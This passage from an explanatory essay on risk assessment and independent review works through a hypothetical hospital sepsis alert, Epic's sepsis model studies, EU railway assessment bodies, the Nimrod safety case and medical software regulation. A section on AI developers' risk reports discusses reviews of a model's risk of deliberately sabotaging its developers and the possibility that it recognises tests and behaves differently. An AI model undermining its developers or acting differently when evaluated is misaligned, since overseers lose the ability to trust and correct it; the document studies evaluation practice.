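Suppose the tool flags 80% of patients who have sepsis (its sensitivity) and raises no alert for 90% of those who don't (its specificity) at both hospitals. Each hospital runs it on 10,000 admissions a year. Ashdown uses it only for patients who arrive through the emergency department with signs of infection, and 10% of them have sepsis. Birchwood uses it for everyone. Most of Birchwood's admissions are short planned stays for chemotherapy or tests, so only 1% of its total admissions involve sepsis, even though its long-stay patients are at much higher risk.

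| | Ashdown | Birchwood |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients with sepsis** | 1,000 | 100 |
| **True alarms** | 800 | 80 |
| **False alarms** | 900 | 990 |
| **Share of alarms that are true** | 47% | 7% |
| **Share of alarms staff act on** | 90% | 40% |
| **Sepsis cases caught through the tool** | 720 (72%) | 32 (32%) |

Almost half of Ashdown's alarms are real, so staff have good reason to keep answering them. Birchwood's nurses get about twelve false alarms for every true one and have stopped responding to most of them. The table is based on the assumption that they ignore true and false alarms equally often. Experienced nurses might do better, but they would do worse if the true alarms tended to come when the ward was busiest.

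Whether catching 32% is harmful depends on what the tool replaced. Suppose nurses at both hospitals used to catch 60% of cases in time through routine checks, and both hospitals drop those checks when the tool arrives. Ashdown then catches 720 cases instead of 600, while Birchwood catches 32 instead of 60, even though the maker's file and the tool's accuracy are unchanged. If the hospitals keep the checks, the tool is unlikely to make things worse unless false alarms use up the time nurses need for them. An assessor with little time on the ward should probably spend much of it finding out what staff have stopped doing since the tool arrived.

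Sensitivity and specificity also change from one hospital to another. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists results for the first Epic sepsis model at nine hospitals, ranging from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.72. The model did worse at hospitals where sepsis was more common, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. An assessor therefore needs local figures for both the tool's accuracy and how staff respond to it.

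### Crediting the safeguards

Under the UK procedure, a team can avoid a risk, limit it, transfer it to someone else or accept it. One of the government's examples of transfer is telling users that they are responsible for verifying the system's outputs. That may change who is blamed for an error, but it protects Birchwood's patients only if the nurse has time to check the outputs. An assessor should judge a safeguard by the harm it prevents on this ward, and ask for evidence of this.

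Some safeguards can make a model perform worse. Many hospitals mute repeat alerts for several hours to spare their staff, as Wong and colleagues recommend. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's score fell from 0.62 to 0.53, hardly better than chance. They think early false alarms silenced later alerts just as some patients were about to develop sepsis. Their simulation used the version Epic supplies before any local tuning, so a tuned model's score might fall less. Still, a hospital that plans to mute alerts should first check its own records to see which patients' alerts it would mute.

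Using the tool on fewer patients might be a better safeguard for Birchwood. The UK government recommends a narrow scope because it makes the benefits and risks easier to map. Suppose 1,000 of Birchwood's patients are on long-stay wards and account for 80 of its 100 sepsis cases. If the hospital used the tool only there, it would get 64 true alarms and 92 false ones. If nurses acted on 90% of the alarms, they would catch about 58 cases through the tool, compared with 32 before. Both the 90% and the tool's accuracy on these sicker patients are assumptions that the hospital should test in a trial.

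Birchwood could also keep its routine checks everywhere. They would catch 12 of the 20 cases on the other wards. On the long-stay wards, they would catch about 13 of the 22 cases missed with the tool, if the two methods fail independently. That would bring the total caught to 83 out of 100.

But the two methods may well fail on the same patients. Transplant patients take drugs that suppress the immune system, and some never develop the fever that both the tool and the nurse look for. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) cites a similar problem in software engineering. In one experiment, 27 programs written separately to the same specification failed together far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. In the worst case, the routine checks would catch none of the patients the tool had missed, and the total would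 be 70.

The residual risk at Birchwood is therefore between 17 and 30 missed cases a year, compared with 40 with routine checks alone. The assessor should report the range, because a single figure would hide how much the risk depends on whether the two methods miss the same patients.

### Deciding what is acceptable, and for how long

Somebody then has to compare the residual risk with an acceptance criterion, ideally one chosen before the results came in. The UK government offers five levels of risk appetite, from "averse" to "eager", with sample wording for each. In the sample for harm to people, the strictest level, read literally, rules out less than the next one, because an "averse" organisation has zero appetite for projects with a high chance of harming people's well-being, while a "minimal" one accepts only projects with a low chance. This wording needs correcting when departments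 adapt the samples, as the government tells them to do.

A usable criterion for Birchwood would be more specific, such as "no more than 30 missed cases a year, and no ward worse off than before the tool". The plan above would just meet the first half. Comparing the tool with past performance is a natural test, and European railway rules allow a similar comparison with an existing system, but such comparisons can make a low standard permanent. If comparable hospitals miss only 10 cases in 100, Birchwood's board might reasonably decide that 30 is too many and hire another night nurse.

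An assessment should also name the events that would reopen it. The UK government suggests reassessing when the underlying model changes. A trigger works best if someone can measure it. In the earlier example of a ward that has dropped its routine checks, one trigger is the monthly share of alarms that staff act on falling below 75%. The tool flags 80% of cases, so staff must act on at least 75% of alarms to match the 60% of cases that the checks used to catch (0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60). Below that, the ward is less safe than it was before the tool. Other triggers might be a new software version, a change in the laboratory's night hours or a decision to use the tool on another ward.

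### What happened with Epic's sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the first version of Epic's model when outsiders published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) looked back at 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's health system between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it alerted on 18% of all stays.

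The researchers also compared the model with what doctors were already doing. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time. Doctors were already treating many of the patients it flagged, so it added less value than even its low detection rate suggests.

Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from how each side defined sepsis and which scores it counted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained in University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health agencies use, and excluded scores generated after a clinician had intervened. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and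 not clinically meaningful, though he did not think its analysis was wrong.

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. Epic also switched to the international consensus definition of sepsis, according to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review. The first version was a fairly simple regression model, while the second combines many decision trees. The first also used antibiotics as a predictor, so it could partly learn from doctors who already suspected sepsis.

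In their 2026 study, Wong and colleagues ran both versions of the sepsis model on the same patients, and the second version did better at all four health systems. With thresholds set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first. Its correct warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting sepsis.

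The live alerts may have made the model appear more accurate than it was. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if a clinician had ordered both a culture and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a clinician to order them. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found no rise in the sepsis rate after the switch, and the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version.

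None of these accuracy figures measures whether patients do better. Kshatri (2026), in *From AUC to Action*, argues that emergency departments should judge an alert by whether it changes care safely, for instance by getting antibiotics to patients sooner without overtreatment. Few researchers have measured this. Only three of 11 sepsis alert studies in the 2025 review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* looked at results in real care.

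The best of this evidence is encouraging. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised study of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, in which an alert combined with an automatic message to a pharmacist cut the median time to antibiotics from 3.0 to 2.3 hours. In a randomised trial at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60% to 68%. Both trials tested an alert together with a particular response in a particular place, so their results may not apply to a hospital where nobody responds to the alert.

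Larger studies report fewer deaths, but their results are less certain. Across five hospitals that used TREWS, another sepsis warning system, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when staff confirmed an alert within three hours, according to *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*. But nobody randomised response times, and staff may have responded fastest on well-staffed shifts, which are better for patients regardless of the alerts.

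RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, sent alerts from a different Epic model, which predicts deterioration in general, straight to its rapid response teams. Pennic (2026), in *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams*, reports an 18% reduction in mortality. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes the result only as an association and adds that the teams were called out more often. If the alerts did save lives, the decision to send them straight to these teams probably contributed.

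### When assessors disagree

Competent assessors may reach different answers about the same system. Dutta and colleagues scored one set of a model's predictions against three established definitions of sepsis. The number of cases ranged from 2,366 to 5,832 depending on the definition. The model scored 0.94 under the definition used for US hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the international consensus definition and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance.

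Assessors can also differ over whether the model gives doctors new information. When Dutta and colleagues counted only predictions made before a doctor had ordered a lactate test, often an early sign that the doctor suspects sepsis, the score under the consensus definition fell from 0.89 to 0.75. In a similar comparison at four health systems, Wong and colleagues found a drop of at most 0.02. The hospitals and methods differed, and either could explain the gap.

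Commercial assessors have even more freedom. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an AI evaluation start-up, says in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* that clients help define what counts as good "a hundred percent of the time". This is sensible because clients know their own work, but a client could also steer the assessor towards the most flattering definition.

Assessors can trace much of their disagreement to a few choices and show how each one affects the answer. Dutta and colleagues did this by reporting all three definitions side by side. A hospital can also settle the definition, the time window and the acceptance criterion before anyone sees the results, which makes it hard to choose flattering ones afterwards. A trial could resolve some factual disputes, such as whether nurses will act on 90% of alarms. Other disputes are about values, such as how many false alarms are worth one earlier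 diagnosis, and the hospital's board should decide those itself.

This reply works better for accuracy figures than for whole assessments. None of these studies had two teams assess the same ward separately, so they can't show how much the final verdicts would differ. A hospital facing a close or costly decision could pay for two assessments and use the difference between them to judge how uncertain it should be.

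### Harms too rare to count

Historical data help least with the rarest harms. If Birchwood completes a year of 10,000 admissions without a particular kind of accident, it can conclude with 95% confidence, using the same arithmetic as for the 59 clean records, only that such accidents happen in fewer than about 3 admissions in 10,000. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, Birchwood would need about 300,000 admissions without such an accident, which would take 30 years. The software would have changed many times by then.

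Hospitals could pool their records. If all 731 hospitals that use the second Epic model had 10,000 admissions a year, together they would reach 300,000 in about two weeks. But every hospital would have to notice and report the accident, and the pooled rate would be an average over very different wards, so it could be reassuringly low even if the rate at Birchwood were not.

The UK government recognises that AI projects lack historical data, and advises teams to combine whatever records exist with tests of the model, expert judgement and trials in a safe setting. One good way to do this is to break a rare accident into more common steps and measure how often each one happens. Suppose Birchwood's logs show that the link to the laboratory fails on two nights a year. The hospital runs ten drills in which an engineer cuts the link, and the night staff notice in nine. That suggests one unnoticed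 failure every five years. With 100 sepsis cases a year, a patient would develop sepsis on such a night about once every 18 years.

However, one failure in only ten drills is compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45%, which would shorten the 18 years to about four. The estimate also assumes that link failures, inattentive staff and sepsis are unrelated, but all three might be more common during a winter surge. The calculation is still useful because it shows Birchwood where to spend its money. An automatic warning when the link fails would cost little and remove most of this risk.

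No such calculation covers accidents that nobody has imagined. For those, the hospital depends on staff who report odd events, a way to switch the tool off, and a plan for the hours after something goes wrong. The UK government calls a response plan "important but often overlooked".

### Systems without a fixed use

Everything so far assumes that the assessor can describe the use, which is much harder for a general-purpose model. Suppose Birchwood gives its staff an AI assistant to draft discharge letters, and a doctor asks it for the dose of a transplant drug. An assessment of letter-writing would not show whether the answer is safe. It also matters who the users are, and Chowdhury says that marketing the same product to under-18s instead of adults can "completely change the game".

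Agents, which carry out a series of actions with little supervision, are even harder to assess. Ghanem and Al-Bander consider a system more of an agent the more loosely people specify its goal, the more directly it affects the world, the more strongly it pursues goals and the further ahead it plans. The sepsis tool is low on all four, while an assistant that reads patients' records and orders tests by itself would be much higher.

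Shea Brown of BABL AI told Fathom that agents are the hardest systems to test because they can face so many different situations. If a company hasn't built its own way to test an agent, Brown says, an outside auditor can at best attack the system to find weaknesses, or test its components one at a time and then judge whether the whole is "probably safe to use". That judgement is shaky because an agent can go wrong through a sequence of steps that each look harmless.

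The most promising approach is for the deployer to create the boundary that the product lacks. Birchwood could let the assistant draft letters but not send them, hide the drug charts from it, and allow it to order up to 20 blood tests a night but no medicines. The assessor then doesn't have to predict everything the assistant might do, because however it behaves, it can't order more than 20 needless tests a night as long as the limit holds. The assessment can concentrate on whether the software enforces the limits, which a tester can try to break, and on the harm still possible within them. A written policy against doctors asking about doses is a much weaker boundary. Birchwood could check it by reading a sample of the questions staff ask, and reopen the assessment when a new kind of question becomes common.

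These limits make a general-purpose assistant less useful, because much of its appeal is that staff can use it for things nobody planned. They also do little to prevent harm from people relying on the assistant. A doctor who no longer rereads the letters may send one with the wrong dose, even if the assistant never exceeds its permissions.

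## Independent review of someone else's risk assessment

Suppose Birchwood's own safety team worked out that its plan would leave 17 to 30 missed sepsis cases a year, and the hospital's board wants an outsider's opinion before accepting that risk. The board could ask for a risk review or a second assessment.

In a risk review, an independent reviewer judges whether the team did its assessment properly and whether the assessment supports its conclusion. The reviewer starts from the team's document. They might ask why the team assumed that nurses will act on 90% of alarms, or notice that the lower figure of 17 holds only if the tool and the routine checks fail independently. The board learns whether the team's reasoning is sound, but it still has only one estimate of the risk.

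In a second assessment, a new team starts on the ward and makes its own list of hazards and its own estimate, ideally without reading the first team's work. This costs about as much as the original assessment, and the board may have to reconcile two answers, but the new team may think of a hazard that the first one missed. A reviewer can do that too, but may find it harder after reading the first team's list.

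People may use "independent assessment" to mean that an outsider made an assessment, reviewed an existing one, or repeated one from scratch. A board that pays for a review but thinks it has bought a second assessment will overestimate how hard anyone has looked for missing hazards.

### How European railways divide the work

EU railway law gives these tasks to different bodies. The main rules are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013*, which the Commission amended in 2015. They cover technical, operational and organisational changes to the railway, such as a train operator replacing the software that controls train doors.

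The operator is then the "proposer" of the change. If the new software could affect safety, the operator must decide whether the change is significant. It considers the worst credible result of a failure, how new and complex the change is, whether it can monitor and undo the change, and whether recent minor changes add up to something larger. For a significant change, the operator must identify the hazards and show that it has reduced each risk to an acceptable level. It can do this by applying a recognised code of practice, comparing the new system with one already proved safe in use, or estimating how often harm would happen and how severe it would be.

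The operator must also appoint an assessment body, or AsBo, unless the law already designates one. The AsBo judges whether the operator followed the required process and whether the results are suitable. It must be independent of the people who design, assess and run the system, but it can be a separate unit of the operator's own company.

A guide by Jovicic for the EU Agency for Railways, *Explanatory Note on the CSM Assessment Body in Regulation (EU) N°402/2013*, explains how the AsBo works. The AsBo studies the change and the operator's plans, then decides which risks are the most serious, regardless of how the operator rated them. It can work from samples, but it must examine the most serious risks in depth. With the doors, it could follow one hazard, a door that opens while the train is moving, from the meeting where somebody raised it to the evidence that the finished software prevents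 it. Jovicic calls this a "vertical slice". Like an assurance practitioner, the AsBo can keep the details of its plan from the operator so that its checks stay unpredictable.

The AsBo may not tell the operator how to fix the problems it finds, because it would later have to judge its own idea. It can offer guidance that would suit any similar project, such as how to interpret a standard, but it can't recommend a particular design, technology or safeguard. The drawback is that the person who best understands a flaw may also have the best idea for fixing it. Under the same rule, a reviewer at Birchwood could point out that nobody had tested the 90% assumption, but couldn't advise the hospital to hire a second night nurse.

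The operator remains responsible throughout. It can reject the AsBo's conclusions if it documents its reasons, and it must sign a declaration that it has controlled all identified hazards and risks to an acceptable level.

A notified body instead checks whether the train meets the EU's technical specifications, requirement by requirement. Jovicic contrasts these "standard based checks" with the AsBo's professional judgement. The industry's own standards for signalling and train software add an independent safety assessor, who works much like an AsBo but doesn't have to prove their competence to an outside authority.

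| Who | Task for the new door software | Basis of the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Proposer** | Finds the hazards, chooses the safeguards and accepts the remaining risk | Its own risk assessment |
| **AsBo** | Judges the proposer's process and results | Professional judgement, deepest on the worst risks |
| **Notified body** | Checks the train against the technical specifications | Comparison with each written requirement |
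| **Independent safety assessor** | Does similar work to the AsBo under industry standards | Professional judgement, with no duty to be accredited |

The law obliges some of these bodies to accept each other's work so that the operator doesn't pay twice. An AsBo with the right skills can also do the independent safety assessor's job. But an AsBo doesn't have to accept a report from an unaccredited assessor unless it can verify the assessor's competence, independence and methods, or ask for more checks.

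Notified bodies have less freedom. Some rejected reports from in-house AsBos because these weren't third parties. The agency responded with a note by Jovicic (2022), *Clarification Note on the acceptance by a NoBo of the results*, which explains that the law doesn't allow them to refuse on that ground. A notified body must still confirm that the AsBo's accreditation or official recognition is valid, that it and the AsBo examined the same system, and that the operator signed its declaration. It must also copy any conditions for safe use into its own certificate, and it can object if it has justified doubts about the operator's assumptions or results. These rules avoid duplicated work but make it easier for later checks to miss an AsBo's mistake.

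An AsBo's report is valid in other countries only if the system will run under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and equivalent criteria for acceptable risk. By that rule, Birchwood couldn't adopt a review done for Ashdown unchanged, but it would need further work only on whatever differs.

### How companies avoided review

The agency surveyed how well this system worked in Jovicic's *Report on the return of Experience (REX)* (2018). It sent questionnaires to 115 national authorities, certifiers and AsBos, and 38 replied. They reported that companies classed only 2% to 5% of changes as significant. Most changes to a railway may well be minor, but the companies' written justifications were usually very poor or missing. The agency concluded that companies were misusing the rule to avoid the formal process and the cost of an AsBo. Many companies also feared showing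 their internal problems to an outsider, even one bound by confidentiality.

The AsBo can't correct this because it has no role in deciding whether a change is significant. National safety authorities are responsible for supervising those decisions, but some told the agency that they didn't check how companies applied the method.

Companies that did appoint an AsBo often waited until they had settled the design, when it was too late to change much. Some wrote up their risk assessment at the end of the project as "cosmetic paper work". Some big companies narrowed the AsBo's task by contract and didn't want its report to state those limits clearly. Too few people understood both railways and risk assessment. Jovicic describes a vicious circle in which companies avoid formal assessments, so there is little demand for such experts, and the shortage gives companies another reason to avoid assessments.

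More than half of the replies came from AsBos, which earn more if more changes count as significant, and the agency didn't survey railway companies directly. The findings may therefore be too harsh, although some authorities and AsBos who saw the draft thought it was too kind to the big companies. The agency still concluded that the method was effective, because the minority who understood it reported good results. This is weak evidence because these companies tended to have the most experience of managing risk.

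Some respondents wanted the law to treat every change that affects safety as significant by default. Deciding which changes are significant could easily become a problem in hospitals too. If Birchwood can decide for itself that a software update is too minor to need a review, it will be tempted to do so whenever one would be slow or embarrassing.

### Reviews of AI developers' risk reports

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that develop the most capable AI models, divides third-party assessment into three functions: confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

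An outsider can try to confirm a developer's risk assessment by rerunning its tests, examining whether the tests measure the right thing, or tracing the reasoning from the evidence to the conclusion. A test meant to show whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon, for example, might instead measure general knowledge of microbiology. These checks catch different mistakes. Rerunning a badly designed test will give the same misleading result, while reading only the design won't reveal errors in how the developer ran the test. A reviewer who works from documents sees how the developer intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they perform.

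For robustness, outsiders test the developer's safety claims with their own methods, including attempts to break through the safeguards. These tests are part of a second assessment because they produce new evidence, but testing one claim doesn't give an estimate of the whole risk. For supplementation, outside experts help the developer with its own assessment, for instance by designing a test that requires biosecurity knowledge. Under the rail rules, anyone who had helped in this way couldn't then act as the AsBo for the same change.

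The Frontier Model Forum is less strict about separating these roles. It wants the people who rerun tests to be independent of the model's development, but it also recommends repeated feedback between reviewers and developers. That makes sense while the methods are new, because developers can fix weak arguments quickly, but a reviewer who helps fix an argument has a reason to judge it favorably.

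Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published several risk reports and outside reviews of them. In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a very low but not fully negligible risk of Anthropic's models contributing substantially to a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. Anthropic published the report with an internal review and an independent review by METR, a research organisation that tests what advanced AI systems can do (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025).

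The disagreements are easiest to follow in a later review. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable one, was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company reasoned that the model couldn't easily do the job of even an entry-level Anthropic researcher, and that automation would show up in AI research before it reached other fields, giving early warning. The model did too well on most of Anthropic's tests for them to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

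For METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared the survey questions, an internal review and some results from its monitoring of the pace of AI research. METR raised several objections:

- On the key question, whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months with modest improvements to its tools, the lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". All 16 people could have chosen it while believing that the chance was 40%, which is hardly very low.
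- Five people had at first given a different answer. Anthropic went back to those five to clarify what they meant, which METR thought could push answers towards lower risk, although it saw no sign of strong pressure.
- Anthropic then reported that none of the 16 thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) describes this as counting a missing response as a negative one.
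- AI could speed up research dangerously without replacing researchers completely, for instance if it ran all the experiments while people chose the direction.

METR expected Anthropic to correct the sentence about the 16 staff and one smaller overstatement, so it also published an updated review that dropped those two objections and kept the others.

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to show this. METR based its agreement on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. With only Anthropic's original report, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. A reviewer who had to finish before the model's release would have had to rely more on that report, because there would have been no evidence from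 public use.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which covers the risk of the same model deliberately undermining its developers or users, reached a similar conclusion. METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, and found some of the reasoning weak, partly because the model might recognise a test and behave differently. It dropped or softened some objections after Anthropic privately gave it more information. METR may have been right to do so, but readers of the public report can't check that information. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication of the review on automated research. It neither vetoed nor redacted anything, and METR wants future agreements to allow only redactions.

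METR also makes its own risk assessments. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the danger from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, and was produced with the companies' participation. Readers therefore can't tell from METR's name alone whether a report reviews someone else's assessment or presents METR's own.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now has a section on external review, which covers how to select reviewers and what access they get. But the blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of its directors, could have requested an outside review of the August 2026 risk report but had not.

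### Does a deep enough review become a risk assessment?

A sceptic might argue that assurance, review and assessment can't really be separated:

1. The criteria for assurance can include "The hospital has an adequate risk assessment."
2. Nobody can judge whether a risk assessment is adequate without a view of the risk.
3. Forming a view of the risk is risk assessment.
4. So anyone who does assurance deeply enough is doing risk assessment.

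If this is right, a hospital that buys thorough assurance has no need to buy an assessment as well.

Rules can require an assessment to be adequate. EU rail law does so when it requires the AsBo to judge whether the results are suitable. But "adequate" is too vague for ordinary assurance. A rule-writer could use narrower criteria, such as that the assessment covers every ward, each figure has a source and each safeguard has a named owner. Birchwood's assessment could meet all of these and still leave out the night-time failures of the link to the laboratory. Judging adequacy therefore requires the kind of professional judgement that AsBos make, which is risk review and not assurance in the narrow sense.

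A reviewer can make part of this judgement without forming a view of the risk. METR didn't need one to notice that a missing answer had been treated as a "no", or that "less than 50%" can't support "very low". A reviewer at Birchwood could also object, without estimating anything, that the figure of 17 assumes independent failures.

Approving an assessment is harder than rejecting one. A single bad step can show that the argument fails, but to approve it the reviewer has to believe that nothing important is missing, which requires some knowledge of what could kill patients on this ward. AsBos need the same kind of knowledge to decide which risks to examine in depth.

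METR's reviews offer a small test of this premise, because METR rated Anthropic's reasoning separately from whether it agreed with the conclusion. If judging the assessment were the same as judging the risk, the two ratings should match. They differed on the main claim about automated research, where METR found significant problems with the reasoning but agreed with the claim. Still, METR's own view of the risk affected how serious it thought the flaws were. It reserved its most serious label, "critical", for flaws that would make it significantly disagree with the conclusion. Without outside evidence, it would have asked Anthropic for much more information and might have used that label if the answers weren't good enough.

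The third premise is the weakest. A reviewer who has worked on other transplant wards may have a view of the risk, such as knowing that nights are dangerous, but they haven't watched Birchwood's nurse, counted the alarms or estimated the missed cases. A risk assessment also has to establish whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and somebody has to be accountable for that decision. On the railways, the proposer is accountable, and signs the declaration and can overrule the AsBo. An AsBo that finds the proposer's work sound hasn't accepted the risk on the proposer's behalf.

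A review can take about as much work as a new assessment. A reviewer who visits the ward, makes a fresh list of hazards and recalculates every figure has done most of a second assessment, even if the contract calls it a review. A favourable review is worth little unless the reviewer would have been competent to make the assessment. Before relying on a review, Birchwood's board should find out whether the reviewer searched for missing hazards or only checked the ones on the team's list.

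### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after mid-air refuelling, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely leaked or overflowed onto a very hot air duct.

The aircraft had a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis for a team at the Ministry of Defence, and the defence technology company QinetiQ acted as independent adviser. The safety case covered the part of the aircraft where the fire probably started, but rated the danger there as improbable.

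The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the official inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. He found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified, while giving its customer the impression that the work was finished. QinetiQ approved that work without reading BAE's reports. Many of those involved assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown successfully for more than 30 years.

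The Nimrod case is strong evidence against relying on a reviewer's signature, but we can learn little from it about how well a competent review works, because nobody carried one out. Anyone who read the reports could have counted the open hazards without knowing anything about aircraft fires. This supports the reply that a reviewer can find serious flaws without estimating the risk.

The duct hazard would have been harder for a reviewer to catch. Someone who read every page and trusted the contents would have found the hazard listed with a reassuring rating. To challenge that rating, they would have needed to know how often Nimrods leaked fuel, or to look inside an aircraft and see how close the fuel system was to the duct. An AsBo's vertical slice might have uncovered the error, because fire is an obvious choice for an in-depth check. A second assessment might have too, unless the new team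 had also assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", to encourage their authors to look for dangers instead of collecting reasons to think the aircraft was safe. A reviewer can check for this problem by asking what the authors did to find out whether they were wrong. For the Nimrod, one good answer would have been that they had searched the fleet's fuel-leak records.

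## Medical AI: product approval, certification and local checks

English hospitals must write a safety case, as the Nimrod team did, when they install new clinical software. Regulators elsewhere rely more on checking the product before anyone buys it. If the maker of the sepsis tool sells it in the United States, the European Union and England, several bodies may examine the tool or its paperwork before a hospital uses it. Of the arrangements described here, only England's require a hospital to assess the full clinical risk of its own use of the software.

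### What the FDA reviews

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including much of the software that helps diagnose disease or guide treatment. The maker states an intended use, and the FDA judges the evidence for that use. For the riskiest devices, the law requires "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Here the phrase refers to the device's benefits and risks, whereas accountants use it to describe how sure they are about a statement.

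Most AI devices take a shorter route, 510(k). The maker shows that its product is as safe and effective as a device already on sale with the same intended use. A new kind of device that poses a low or moderate risk can take a third route, De Novo. The FDA used this route in April 2024 to authorise Sepsis ImmunoScore, an AI tool from Prenosis. Makers of similar tools can now use that product as their comparison.

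Much of the FDA reviewers' work is risk review, because they mostly read the maker's own studies and risk analysis. But the agency also decides for itself whether the benefits outweigh the risks, which a railway AsBo never does. In that sense the FDA takes part in a risk assessment, but it considers only the patients and settings in the intended use as a whole, and doesn't check local conditions such as who covers the night shift at Birchwood.

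The FDA never reviews many predictive tools. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, provided, among other things, that clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations. FDA guidance from 2022, revised in January 2026, gave a sepsis alert as an example of software that still counts as a device. Yet the first version of Epic's sepsis model spread to hundreds of hospitals without FDA authorisation. The rules for generative AI are not yet settled. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reports that in August the agency published a discussion paper on the technology's "unique risks".

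### Changes authorised in advance

The maker of an AI device may want to retrain it every year, and a full application each time would be slow. US law therefore allows a predetermined change control plan. In it, the maker lists the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application as long as it follows the plan.

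A plan for the sepsis tool might allow yearly retraining if the new version catches at least 80% of the cases in a fixed set of test records and sends no more false alarms than the old one. The FDA reviews this test in advance, then the maker runs it and decides whether the new version has passed. This is a first-party check against criteria a regulator has accepted, although FDA inspectors can look at the records later.

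If such criteria only required each version to be no more than one percentage point worse than the last, ten updates could take the tool from 80% to 70% without violating them. Comparing every version with the original would prevent this. An update that met the criteria could still shift more of Birchwood's alerts into the night, so the hospital needs to know about each update before it arrives.

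### The notified body's two jobs

In the EU, the maker chooses and pays a notified body, as PIP did with TÜV Rheinland. The Medical Device Regulation classifies software by the harm that a wrong decision based on it could cause. A sepsis tool would probably fall into one of the two highest classes, IIb or III.

The notified body audits the company's quality system and examines technical documentation, which includes test results, a risk management file and an evaluation of the clinical evidence. It reads this documentation for every class III device, but for most class IIb devices it reads only a sample, with at least one device from each group of similar products. It could therefore certify a company that makes several such tools without first reading the sepsis tool's documentation. It audits the company at least once a year afterwards, and the company must report plans for substantial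 changes to its quality system or range of devices.

The notified body checks that the file contains what the regulation requires, which is assurance. It must also consider whether the maker has adequately weighed the benefits against the risks, which is risk review. Both tasks lead to the same CE mark, so a hospital can't tell from the mark how closely anyone questioned the maker's reasoning. The AI Act adds requirements for AI devices that need a notified body.

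### Two safety cases in England

England has two further standards for health software, DCB0129 for the maker and DCB0160 for the organisation that deploys it. NHS England has had both under review. The 2018 versions require each organisation to keep a hazard log, estimate the risks and write a safety case. Each must also appoint a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician with suitable training and experience, to approve the work.

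The division makes sense because the maker knows the software and the hospital knows the ward. For example, the maker can't remove the hazard that an alert goes unanswered, so its safety case might state that the tool is safe to use only if a trained nurse is free to respond. Birchwood then has to address this condition in its own safety case. It would have to record honestly in its log that one nurse covers too many patients at night. The hospital would then have to add a safeguard, accept the risk openly or leave the tool switched off.

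The standards are weak on independence because neither requires an outsider to examine either safety case. The hospital must confirm that the maker has complied with DCB0129, which gives its staff a reason to read the maker's case critically. But the hospital's own case may be reviewed only by its safety officer and managers, who may have already promised the tool to the board. Requiring an outsider's signature would add little, since the Nimrod team had an independent adviser and it didn't help, but a reviewer who spent a night on the ward might add a good deal.

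### A label for predictive tools

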